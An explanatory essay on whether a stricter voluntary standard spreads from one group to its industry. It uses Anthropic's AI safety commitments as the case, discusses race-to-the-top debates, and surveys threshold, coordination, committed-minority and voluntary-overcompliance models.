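# Whether a Stricter Standard Adopted by One Group Spreads to Its Industry or Society

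## What it means for a stricter standard to spread

Companies, professions, religious communities and states sometimes hold themselves to a stricter standard than law or custom requires, partly in the hope that others will follow. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, released Claude Opus 4 with protections that no law required. AI systems called classifiers screened requests and answers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used additional computing power and occasionally blocked harmless questions. More than 100 security controls guarded the model's weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy. Anthropic added these protections although it had not yet established that the model was dangerous enough to need them, and it published a detailed report that it hoped other companies would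 use to build similar ones. In *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that if Anthropic could restrain itself without hurting its business, safety practices in the wider industry might improve.

Whether a stricter standard spread from one group depends on how widely others adopted it and whether the first group had much to do with their decision. For example, a scandal can frighten a whole industry into adopting a safeguard that one group already used, in which case that group acted earlier but did not cause the others to follow.

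The *stricter group* is the people, firms or states that hold themselves to a higher standard than law or custom requires. *Outsiders* are those in the same industry or society who have not adopted that standard. The *baseline* is the conduct that was normal or legally required before the stricter group acted. Baselines change over time. In 2023 an AI company went beyond its legal duties by publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, but California and New York have since passed laws that require such plans from the largest developers.

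Much of the recent argument concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there had been three to five, all American, until the Chinese company DeepSeek caught up with their engineering (CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). The main American developers in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Amodei says they are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the performance of American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Kimi K3 is an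 open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and run it, so a safeguard that depends on the developer's servers would not restrict its users.

### Four degrees of spread

"Other companies followed" can describe very different outcomes. It helps to separate four.

1. **Outsiders endorse the standard.** They call it right in public, and their conduct may not change at all. In September 2026 the five American developers and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits but carries no penalties.
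2. **Outsiders write it into policy.** Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a plan for testing its models for severe risks and matching safeguards to the results, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar plans within a few months.
3. **Outsiders practise it.** Some companies now run classifiers against biological weapons much like those on Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic (2026) in its review of the policy.
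4. **Outsiders keep practising it when it is costly.** A rival gets this far only if it leaves such a classifier running while customers complain or a competitor pulls ahead.

The drawbacks in the last case can be mundane. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that when a journalist asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026, the question triggered a switch to a weaker model. A company with less conviction might loosen its filters after a week of such switches. The stricter group can also abandon its own standard. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

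### What might move outsiders

The simplest way for a stricter standard to spread is for one group to show that it can be met. Before anyone runs a strict safeguard on a commercial product, rivals can plausibly object that it would ruin the product. Anthropic now reports that it implemented its May 2025 protections at reasonable cost, which weakens that objection for those protections but does little to weaken it for harder ones. Anthropic doubts that one company could meet the security levels it once envisaged for much stronger models.

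Outsiders may also see the stricter group gaining something they want, such as engineers who prefer to work there, customers who trust its products more, or investors who see lower risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day in November 2026 when Amodei announced a voluntary delay in training, though one day's price change is weak evidence that investors value restraint. This incentive works best for practices that people can observe from outside the company, because a safeguard they can't check gives job candidates and customers little reason to choose one developer over another.

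People often treat a competitor as the competitor has just treated them, and this reciprocity requires no such reward. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a simplified race in pairs. Each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so. When the two players were level, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one. Players who had fallen behind also tended towards Unsafe, which is a problem for anyone hoping to lead by restraint, because giving up speed puts a player behind. The researchers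 turned to these patterns after their preregistered hypotheses failed, and they did not assign the opponents' moves at random, so the result suggests reciprocity but does not prove it.

A stricter standard can spread through market access even to firms that don't care about the example set by those who adopted it. If a state or a large buyer accepts only products that meet the standard, a foreign firm must comply to sell there. It may then sell the compliant product everywhere if making one version is cheaper than making two.

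A stricter standard spreads furthest when it becomes law, because it then applies to firms that would never have volunteered. A voluntary practice can help by giving legislators tested wording and proof that compliance is feasible. Anthropic says voluntary policies, including its own, informed the AI laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an otherwise severe critique, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the policy got OpenAI and DeepMind to write frameworks and that state law later took up the idea.

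### What might hold them back

Restraint by one party can make everyone safer, and outsiders enjoy that benefit whether or not they contribute. This is free riding. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how much it could matter in a race between three AI developers. Each chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin all three, but each developer counts only its own third of the risk it adds, while it keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. It therefore accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

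*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of developers, *r* the monthly discount rate, *κ* a measure of how much a head start improves the odds of winning the market, and *π* the winner's prize as a share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers (3, 0.25%, 0.075 and 0.5) the threshold is about 8.3%. Under a rule that bound all three at once it would be 0.25%, because nobody could gain on anybody else.

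Suppose one developer slows to the pace that such a rule would set. Its rivals respond by cutting their research share from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three developers slowed to that pace, the probability would fall to 6%, so the lone developer achieves about 27% of the possible gain. Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, and the 75% is an assumption. The payoffs also leave out customer revenue and staff recruitment, the forces that could reward the stricter developer. The rivals' response can also reverse. When the prize is smaller relative to what each developer would own anyway, a little restraint by one makes the others speed up.

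The stricter group may also lose the position that led others to watch its example. Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Amodei told the CFR audience that the choice had real commercial consequences. If a careful company falls far enough behind, careless ones will dominate the market. Anthropic made this argument when it dropped its commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

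A stricter standard can also cause resentment. A group that claims one implies that others' standards are lower, and people look for a selfish motive. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's lead official on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning an attempt to obtain rules that would burden its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's fears were sincere, but the suspicion has lasted. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) takes its title, roughly "I really hope Google crushes them", from a user's reply to Amodei's announcement of the training delay. These reactions came from an official and members of the public, and they do not establish that any rival developer refused a safeguard out of spite.

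Finally, voluntary good conduct can reduce the pressure on legislators to act, because they may conclude that the industry is dealing with the problem. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* reports that Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for stalling and argues that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Whether a pledge becomes a draft for a law or an excuse for not passing one depends largely on what the group that made it lobbies for afterwards.

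### The race to the top

Anthropic calls its bet on the favourable channels a "race to the top", in contrast to a race to the bottom, in which competitors cut safeguards to keep up with one another. Amodei (2023) used the phrase before the US Senate, expressing the hope that Anthropic's measures would inspire others to raise the bar further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the strategy should work: other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them; responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices; and detailed public analyses of risk help society to oversee the industry. Its main example is a job candidate who tells the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Amodei describes the strategy as using "market-like forces" to spread responsible practices, not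 as building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

Amodei admits that leading the field lets a company pull its rivals upward more strongly but also accelerates the field. He thinks the race to the top still works from behind, only less powerfully. The case for pushing the frontier depends on how much less, and would be much weaker if a close second could exert most of the same pull. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Amodei calls this pull "hugely more effective" at the frontier, which he presents as a lesson from experience, not a measurement. Mowshowitz replies elsewhere that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one to the top and one to superintelligence, and that this is a poor trade if the "top" is itself inadequate.

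Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, raised a different objection in an April 2025 essay, *Don't rely on a "race to the top"*. He accepts that competition produces some improvements, since customers complain when a model behaves unreliably and its maker hurries to fix it. But he argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely. He calls the difficulty of getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the "adoption problem". Meta, for instance, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did.

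The objection is strongest where one careless developer can do most of the damage. If four companies block help with biological weapons and a fifth does not, a would-be attacker uses the fifth. An average improvement across the industry helps much less here than it would with, for example, factory emissions, where each firm's reduction counts on its own. Amodei does not really dispute this. The same November essay calls for legislation, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Amodei saying that only law can ensure widespread compliance. It is still disputed whether the voluntary race brings such a law closer, and whether the race is worth the speed it adds.

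### Why cause is hard to show

In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach describes Anthropic's founding thesis as having two halves, that powerful AI is coming anyway and that competing on safety would lead rivals to raise their own standards. Dubach says the thesis depends on the second half. That half is a claim about cause, and the obvious evidence for it is a sequence of dates. Amodei told the CFR audience that Anthropic released the first responsible scaling policy and that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. "All" is too strong, because Meta took 17 months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did release theirs after Anthropic did, but that order is compatible with other explanations.

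One alternative explanation is a common cause that affected both the stricter group and the outsiders. In July 2023, two months before the RSP, seven leading AI companies announced joint voluntary commitments that prominently included adversarial testing of models. Companies that had just made the same promises, under the same political attention, might have written similar policies without copying anyone. Outsiders can also influence the stricter group. Amodei conceded at the CFR event that Anthropic sometimes follows its rivals, and according to InfoQ, Anthropic credited OpenAI in a November 2026 essay with assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since that summer.

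Selection is a separate problem, because the outsiders who adopt a standard first are often those who already wanted something like it or find it easy to meet. OpenAI's charter dates from 2018, before Anthropic existed, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) points out that it expresses concern about a competitive race "without time for adequate safety precautions". A company with that concern in its charter was likely to adopt a safety framework early, whoever went first. If researchers find that adopters are more careful than holdouts, the difference may have existed before the adopters took up the standard.

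Nobody can observe what would have happened if the stricter group had done nothing, and this is the main difficulty in judging whether its standard spread. Amodei claims that Anthropic reduces the overall risk from AI compared with a world without Anthropic. Checking this would require knowing which safeguards OpenAI and Google would have adopted on their own and how much slower the field would have moved with one fewer competitor. Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which Amodei has called "almost a side-by-side experiment", is a poor test of the claim because the two companies watch each other. If OpenAI copies a safeguard from Anthropic, the difference between them shrinks, which makes Anthropic's influence look smaller even when it was large.

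In other fields, researchers can recover part of the missing comparison by running experiments that place a strict minority in some groups and not in others, or by comparing firms that faced a stricter competitor with similar firms that did not. Nobody can do the same for AI, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and all of them are exposed to the same rivals. The evidence for AI has to come from whether an outsider copied the specific wording or technique, whether it acted before or after a law was expected, and what reason its staff gave.

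## Models of how a committed minority changes a majority

In a formal model, researchers can add or remove a stricter group and see what changes. The results depend heavily on why people in the model follow one another.

### Thresholds and cascades

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices between two options, such as joining a strike or staying at work, where what a person gains or loses depends on how many others have already acted. A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has, and someone with a threshold of 80 in a crowd of 100 will wait for 80 others.

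Suppose 100 people are in a square where a riot might start, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join after seeing only one rioter. This change raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51 and reduces the number of rioters from 100 to 1.

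Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in one square and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the other. It is easy to make the same mistake about an industry by treating the number of firms that adopted a safeguard as a measure of how much they cared about safety. The instigator behaves the same way in both squares but sets off 99 other people in one and nobody in the other, so a stricter group's influence depends on the outsiders as well as on the group.

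The general rule is short. Let *r*(*t*) be the share who have joined by time *t*, and *F*(*x*) the share of people whose thresholds are *x* or lower. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*[*r*(*t*)].

In Granovetter's threshold model, each person joins once the share of people who have already joined reaches that person's threshold. If 60% have joined, the next round includes everyone with a threshold of 60% or less. The process stops when a round adds nobody. Granovetter modeled a crowd of 100 with a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds around an average of 25. At most six or so people rioted while the standard deviation stayed below about 12.2, but nearly everyone did just above that value. A wider spread gives more people low thresholds, and past the critical width each round adds enough people to trigger another until nearly everyone has joined.

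The outcome also depends on chance and on friendships. Suppose 100 people gather at random from a city where thresholds are evenly spread, as in the first crowd. Granovetter calculated a 37% probability that the crowd contains no instigator, and a 14% probability that it contains one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. So about half of such crowds produce at most one rioter. In simulations where people gave more weight to friends than to strangers, the first crowd most often ended with one rioter instead of 100.

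A person's threshold describes what they will do, which may differ from what they think is right. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom thought stealing cars was wrong but joined in because they would have lost status by refusing. Outsiders can likewise follow a safety standard to keep their status without believing in it, and they might then drop it once enough others have dropped it.

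The problem of a common cause arises here too, because the model is of little use when people respond to the same event instead of to each other. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which a shower starts and people in the street open their umbrellas at about the same time without copying each other.

Thresholds are also hard to measure before people act. Granovetter reports an early test in which David Dozier estimated thresholds from records of when women in 18 Korean villages first adopted family planning, then predicted adoption in five other villages. The threshold method did far better than standard statistics when the estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. Granovetter urged caution because some of the characteristics used for the estimates could not have been known in advance.

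### The tipping point in a coordination problem

Granovetter took thresholds as given. In a *coordination problem*, where each party does best by doing what the others do, they follow from the payoffs. Easley and Kleinberg (2010), in *Cascading Behavior in Networks*, give the standard derivation. Suppose two people who both follow the old norm each receive *a*, two who both follow the new norm each receive *b*, and people who fail to match receive nothing. If a share *p* of the people someone deals with have adopted the new norm, that person can expect (1 − *p*)*a* from keeping the old norm and *pb* from switching. Switching pays when

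*pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*, which rearranges to *p* > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The *tipping point* is the share of adopters above which the rest switch without further pressure. Below it, people who try the new norm do better by going back to the old one.

A stricter standard usually costs something to follow, however many others follow it. Call this cost *c* and subtract it from the payoff to switching. The condition becomes *pb* − *c* > (1 − *p*)*a*, so the tipping point rises to

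(*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b*).

Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, so that everyone agrees the new norm would be better if all adopted it. With no cost of complying, the tipping point is 1/4, or 25%. With a cost of 1 it is 2/4, or 50%. With a cost of 3 it is 4/4, and since a share can't exceed 100%, nobody ever switches for this reason. Even if everyone else had adopted, the cost would use up the whole benefit of matching them. (Centola and colleagues found a critical share of around 25% in an experiment that *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) summarises, but the match with the first figure is a coincidence, because these payoffs were picked for easy arithmetic.)

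Under the formula, a stricter group could also help its standard spread by finding and publishing a cheaper way to comply, which would lower *c*. Halving *c* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the tipping point from 50% to 37.5%, which in a large population could matter more than recruiting a few more members. Anthropic's publication of its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 would help in this way if rivals could use the report to build similar protections more cheaply.

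People also tend to respond to those they deal with rather than to the whole population. Easley and Kleinberg describe a network of 17 people in which the new behaviour has a payoff of 3 and the old one 2, so each person switches once at least 40% of their contacts have. Starting with two people, the new behaviour spreads to five more in three rounds and then stops, because the remaining ten deal mostly with each other. Raising its payoff from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to a third, and then everyone switches. Alternatively, persuading one of the holdouts restarts the spread in that part of the network if that person is well placed, but otherwise nobody else switches.

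### Why a social dilemma has no tipping point

These models require that people gain by matching one another. In a *social dilemma*, each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015) compare the two situations in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, using a five-player game. Each player starts with 5 units and can contribute or keep them. In the dilemma, every contribution gives 2 units to each of the five players, whether or not they contributed. In the tipping game, only contributors receive those 2 units.

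| Other players who contribute | Dilemma: contribute | Dilemma: keep | Tipping game: contribute | Tipping game: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 5 |

In the dilemma, a player who contributes gives up 5 and gets back 2, a net loss of 3 no matter how many others have contributed. No share of adopters therefore makes the next person switch, and a committed minority makes outsiders richer without giving them any reason to join. In the tipping game, contributing becomes the better choice once two others have contributed.

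Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, described the dilemma as two payoff curves that never cross. He also asked how many people must cooperate before they gain from it, even if everyone else free-rides. In the game above, three must cooperate. If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 5. Two contributors would get only 4 each, but three would get 6 each, and the two free riders would get 11 each.

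Before the coalition formed, all five had reason to want a universal agreement, because each would get 10 if everyone contributed. Now the two free riders get 11 and would lose by accepting one. Schelling noticed that, in general, a group that restrains itself unconditionally can become large enough to remove everyone else's reason for making a deal. The coalition can still threaten to disband. If all five promise to contribute only while the others do, each faces a choice between 10 and 5. Such a *conditional commitment*, which binds only while others accept the same limit, gives outsiders a reason to join that unconditional restraint does not.

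Groups can also escape the dilemma by changing the game. Barrett and Dannenberg's example is a technology standard that becomes worth adopting once enough other countries use the technology, unlike a limit on emissions, whose benefits go to everyone. Such standards are rarely the cheapest way to meet an environmental goal, so they also tested a version of the tipping game in which contributing cost 2 more. A player then needed three other contributors to make contributing worthwhile, and universal contribution paid only 8. When groups voted on which game to play, every group that chose a tipping game reached full contribution. But only half the groups chose the tipping game when it was the costlier version. The others stayed in the dilemma, apparently because they might have earned 10 there.

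The same choice can be a coordination problem for one person and a dilemma for another. Schelling's opening example is professional ice hockey players, who mostly played without helmets in 1969. One player told *Newsweek* that this was foolish but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". If players feared ridicule, wearing a helmet would have become easier as more players wore one, and there would have been a tipping point. Others believed that a helmet made them play worse. A player who thought so would have gained an advantage by going without one even if everyone else wore one. Both kinds of player could welcome a compulsory rule, but only those who feared ridicule would follow a committed minority.

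Requiring a behavior can also change how others interpret it. Schelling points out that wearing a helmet voluntarily might look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet that the league requires.

AI safety standards seem to include both kinds. A common format for reporting incidents is more useful to each company when others use it. Slowing down training looks much more like the dilemma. In Gan's model, a careful developer's rivals may follow it part of the way, but matching it fully never becomes the better choice for them.

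### A minority that never changes its mind

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) gives the best-known estimate of how large a *committed minority* must be to change a majority. A committed minority is a group of people who keep to one behaviour whatever the others do. The simulated people in the model receive no payoffs. Each holds opinion A, opinion B, or both. At every step, a randomly chosen speaker voices one of their opinions to a randomly chosen listener.

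- If the listener already holds that opinion, alone or alongside the other, both people keep it and drop any other opinion.
- If the listener doesn't hold it, the listener adds it and now holds both.

At the start, a small committed group holds A and everyone else holds B. Committed people speak and listen like anyone else but never change their view. When an ordinary person who holds B hears A, they become undecided. Hearing A again converts them to A, while hearing B returns them to B. When few people are committed, most of the undecided soon meet someone who holds B, and the majority recovers. But the committed keep making more people undecided, and as the committed group's share grows, the majority's recovery weakens.

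In a very large population, about 65% of people still hold only opinion B when committed supporters of A make up just under 9.789% of the population. At 9.789%, that majority abruptly loses its stability, and everyone ends up with A. The often-repeated figure of 10% comes from this result.

In a finite population A always wins eventually, because the majority can't convert the committed, and chance meetings will at some point favour the committed for long enough to convert everyone else. The wait depends on whether the committed are above or below the critical share. Below it, the wait grows exponentially with the size of the population, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above it, the wait grows logarithmically, so doubling the population adds only a fixed amount. In a group of five the wait is about the same on either side of the critical share, but in a city people would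 live to see the change only if the committed were above it.

The 10% figure depends on four assumptions: anyone can meet anyone, the two opinions are equally easy to adopt, no one is committed to B, and switching opinions is no burden. Xie and colleagues recommend the model specifically for situations where the burden of switching is low. The first assumption may be the least important, because they found similar jumps when they simulated sparser networks with an average of ten contacts per person. The assumption about switching matters more here, since a standard is usually strict because complying with it is a burden.

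The paper's historical example, that the American civil rights movement began shortly after African Americans passed 10% of the population, is a weak illustration of the model. The 10% figure counts all African Americans rather than committed activists, and much of the movement's success came through courts and legislation, which the model leaves out.

Other models give different estimates of how large the minority must be. In *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015) modelled a population in which some people communicate much more than others. A minority of very active communicators could win at about a tenth the size of a randomly chosen one, although partisan divisions made this harder. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the usual threshold for changing social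 conventions at 20–30%, depending on how tightly people cluster, how long they remember past encounters, and whether several contacts reinforce the new behaviour.

When a committed minority acts might matter as much as how large it is. *Role of Committed Minorities in Times of Crisis* (2012) models a network in which such a minority has a negligible effect while consensus is strong, but can bring everyone over to its view when that consensus is close to breaking down. If real industries behave like this, it will often be hard to say how much credit a stricter group deserves for a change, because the change may have required both the group and a scandal.

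### Who adopts first

Xie and colleagues placed committed people at random in a population with no preference between A and B, but real volunteers differ from the people they hope to influence. *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions* (Efferson, Vogt and Fehr, 2020) examines what happens when people like to conform but disagree about which norm is better. Its example is female genital cutting. Where families believe cutting makes a daughter marriageable, each has a reason to do what the families around it do. Scholars have explained footbinding in China the same way. Campaigners against cutting hope that once some families stop, others will follow without further persuasion.

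In the simplest version, all families share one tipping point, and once more than that share of them are persuaded, the rest follow. When families differ in how much they value or fear the practice, each has its own threshold, and Granovetter's rule applies. The population may then have no tipping point, even if everyone is a conformist.

The outcome then depends on whom a campaign persuades. Take ten families with thresholds of 1 through 10, where the family with threshold 10 would never stop just by following the other nine. Suppose a campaign can persuade three families to stop for good. If it picks the three most willing, with thresholds 1, 2 and 3, no one else stops, because the next family needs to see four others stop first. If it picks the families with thresholds 2, 5 and 8, families 1 and 3 follow, then 4, then 6, then 7, for a total of eight. If it persuades the three most resistant,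 all ten stop.

Efferson and colleagues proved that whenever everyone is connected and responds to persuasion, targeting random people produces at least as much further change as targeting willing ones, and targeting resistant people produces at least as much as targeting random ones. Persuading willing families uses the campaign's effort on people who might soon have followed anyway, and leaves only social influence to change the most resistant families.

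The advice to target resistant people is difficult to use because they are hard to persuade. In a field experiment across 122 Sudanese communities, those most in favour of female genital cutting were the least likely to respond to the intervention. When Efferson and colleagues built this into their simulations, the choice of target lost most of its effect. Throughout the simulations, people's opinions before the campaign mattered far more. Change spread whatever the campaigner did if most people were already inclined to change, and hardly spread at all if most were strongly opposed.

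People also tend to mix with others who think as they do. A little of this clustering can help a small campaign, since a new norm can take hold within one cluster before it has to spread through the whole population. Stronger separation usually keeps the norm from spreading beyond that cluster. Choosing whom to target at random then works best, because it places a few adopters in each cluster.

Members of a voluntary stricter group select themselves, so they are nearly always the people most willing to adopt the standard. They can still matter a great deal, as the person with threshold 0 does in Granovetter's square. But their willingness is poor evidence of how willing the next person is, and so is a quick response from a few sympathetic outsiders. Those outsiders may have been the easiest to persuade, in which case the early pace of adoption will overstate how far the standard can spread.

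People sometimes do the opposite of what another group does. In 1956 a council of local male leaders in the Meru district of Kenya, widely regarded as pawns of the colonial authorities, banned female genital cutting. Thousands of people defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades. Efferson and colleagues attribute this partly to people asserting their culture against an outside threat. In their model, members of two groups usually copy their own group's majority but sometimes do the opposite of the other group's majority. As the second tendency grows, the population can settle into a stable division in which one group keeps the harmful practice because the other has given it up.

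More persuasion by the disliked group may then make matters worse. Efferson and colleagues suggest weakening the link between the practice and the group's identity, for example by shifting the rivalry to something harmless. Respected members of the resisting group can help, unless the group decides they are pandering to outsiders.

### An industry of five firms

Most of these results come from models of large populations, but there are five main American AI developers. Each firm that adopts the standard raises the share of adopters by 20 percentage points. Each firm looks at its four rivals, so it sees the share change in steps of 25 percentage points.

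In the earlier coordination problem, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3, the tipping point is 25% if compliance costs nothing. One committed firm brings its rivals exactly to that point, where they are indifferent, and a second tips them. If compliance costs 1, the tipping point is 50%. Two committed firms then leave the other three indifferent, and a third has to commit before the last two follow, which makes the committed firms a majority of the five. If compliance costs 3, even four committed firms give the fifth no reason to join.

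Granovetter's cascade is also more fragile in a small group. Five firms with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 will all adopt the standard. If the firm with threshold 1 appoints a more sceptical chief executive and its threshold rises to 2, only the firm with threshold 0 will adopt it. In a crowd of thousands, someone else would probably have a threshold of 1, and the cascade would continue.

The critical share of 10% that Xie and colleagues found does not carry over to an industry of five firms, where one committed firm makes up 20%. They derived that share for a very large population whose members meet at random and change their minds freely. Under their rules, a single committed firm would eventually convert the other four, but only because the rules leave out a rival that is equally committed to doing less.

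Several other assumptions fail in such a small industry.

- **Equal weight.** Schelling's players all have the same influence and the same payoffs. A market leader's decision affects its rivals more than a straggler's does.
- **Short-sighted choices.** Easley and Kleinberg's people respond only to what their contacts are doing now. A large company knows that its own decision may change what its rivals do next, so it might adopt early to bring them along or hold out for better terms.
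- **Visible conduct.** Granovetter warns that if adopters keep their choice private, others who would have followed don't learn that their threshold has been reached. AI companies can read each other's published policies, but they see much less of what happens inside.
- **No turning back.** In Easley and Kleinberg's cascade nobody who switches ever switches back, because the number of adopters around them only grows. Companies do go back, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, and one reversal can push others below their thresholds.

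Even if we correctly forecast the share of developers who will adopt a stricter standard, we might learn little about safety if one careless developer can do most of the damage. Schelling saw a similar problem in whaling, where the number of ships that hunt without limit is what matters. If there are enough of them, restraint isn't worthwhile for the other ships, however many practice it.

The reward for staying out can also rise as others join. A whaler outside the agreement catches more when the rest hold back, and an AI developer that accepts requests its rivals refuse could win customers from each firm that becomes stricter. Each adoption then makes the next one harder to obtain, which is the reverse of a tipping point. This effect would be much stronger for some safeguards than for others. Few paying customers want help with biological weapons, but many might leave if a filter blocked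 ordinary biology questions.

Schelling looked to enforceable contracts, central decisions, or some way of making everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's as solutions to dilemmas. Five firms can negotiate a conditional commitment far more easily than thousands of parties can, provided each can check that the others are keeping it. But the commitment has to include the firms that matter, and a pact among the five American developers would still leave out the makers of Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

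## Models of firms that exceed the industry baseline

Models of committed minorities take the commitment as given. Economists who study firms usually start by asking what a firm gains from doing more than the law requires, because the firm's reason affects what its rivals do next.

### Paying customers and burdened rivals

The simplest reason for a firm to exceed the industry baseline is that some customers will pay more for a product that does. *Toward a Theoretical Model of Voluntary Overcompliance* (Arora and Gangopadhyay, 1995) describes two firms whose customers all prefer a cleaner product but differ in how much extra they will pay. One firm goes beyond the legal minimum to serve the customers who will pay the most, and the other sells a dirtier, cheaper product to the rest.

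Suppose that quality costs nothing to produce, and that 100 customers value each unit of quality at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $1. If the stricter firm offers a quality of 7, its rival earns most by offering 4. The stricter firm then charges $1.75 and sells to about 58 people, while the rival charges $0.50 and sells to about 29. If the rival matched the stricter firm's quality, the two would compete on price until neither earned anything. If the stricter firm raises its quality to 14, the rival raises its own to 8, deliberately staying below the stricter firm to avoid that price competition.

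These models apply only when customers can see a product's quality and benefit from it themselves. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes meets both conditions, but a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a biological weapon mostly protects people other than the customer.

A firm can also profit from a strict standard by making its rivals meet it. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analyse a market with one dominant firm and many small competitors. The dominant firm can take some action, such as lobbying for a compulsory product standard, that raises costs across the industry. It gains if the market price then rises by more than its own average cost. If the standard adds *m* to the small competitors' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit) and the dominant firm keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by

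*m* / (1 + *ε*/[(1 − *σ*)*η*]),

where *σ* is the dominant firm's market share, *ε* measures how strongly customers cut back when the price rises, and *η* how strongly the small competitors expand. Take a standard that adds $6 to the competitors' marginal cost and $2 to the dominant firm's average cost, with *σ* = 0.5 and *η* = 1. If customers barely react (*ε* = 0.5), the price rises by $3 and the dominant firm comes out ahead. If they react strongly (*ε* = 1.5), the price rises by only $1.50 and the firm has hurt itself.

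Rivals in this model comply because the law requires it, and most would probably fight the law. Not all will, because higher prices can leave the whole industry better off if something keeps new competitors out, as Salop and Scheffman note. Their welfare calculation counts only customers and firms, so a standard that also protects bystanders could be worth having even if a firm supports it out of self-interest.

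This is more or less what David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing. The theory provides a partial test of such accusations, since a firm that wants to raise its rivals' costs has little reason to publish a cheap way to comply.

### How voluntary restraint can weaken the law

A firm may instead exceed the baseline to prevent stricter laws. Innes and Sam (2008) list both motives among the reasons companies voluntarily cut pollution: some may want tighter rules for their rivals, and others may want to deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter rules. The second idea comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000). In its model, citizens must spend money to organise before they can get a law passed. Firms act first, and can voluntarily restrain themselves enough that organising is no longer worth the expense.

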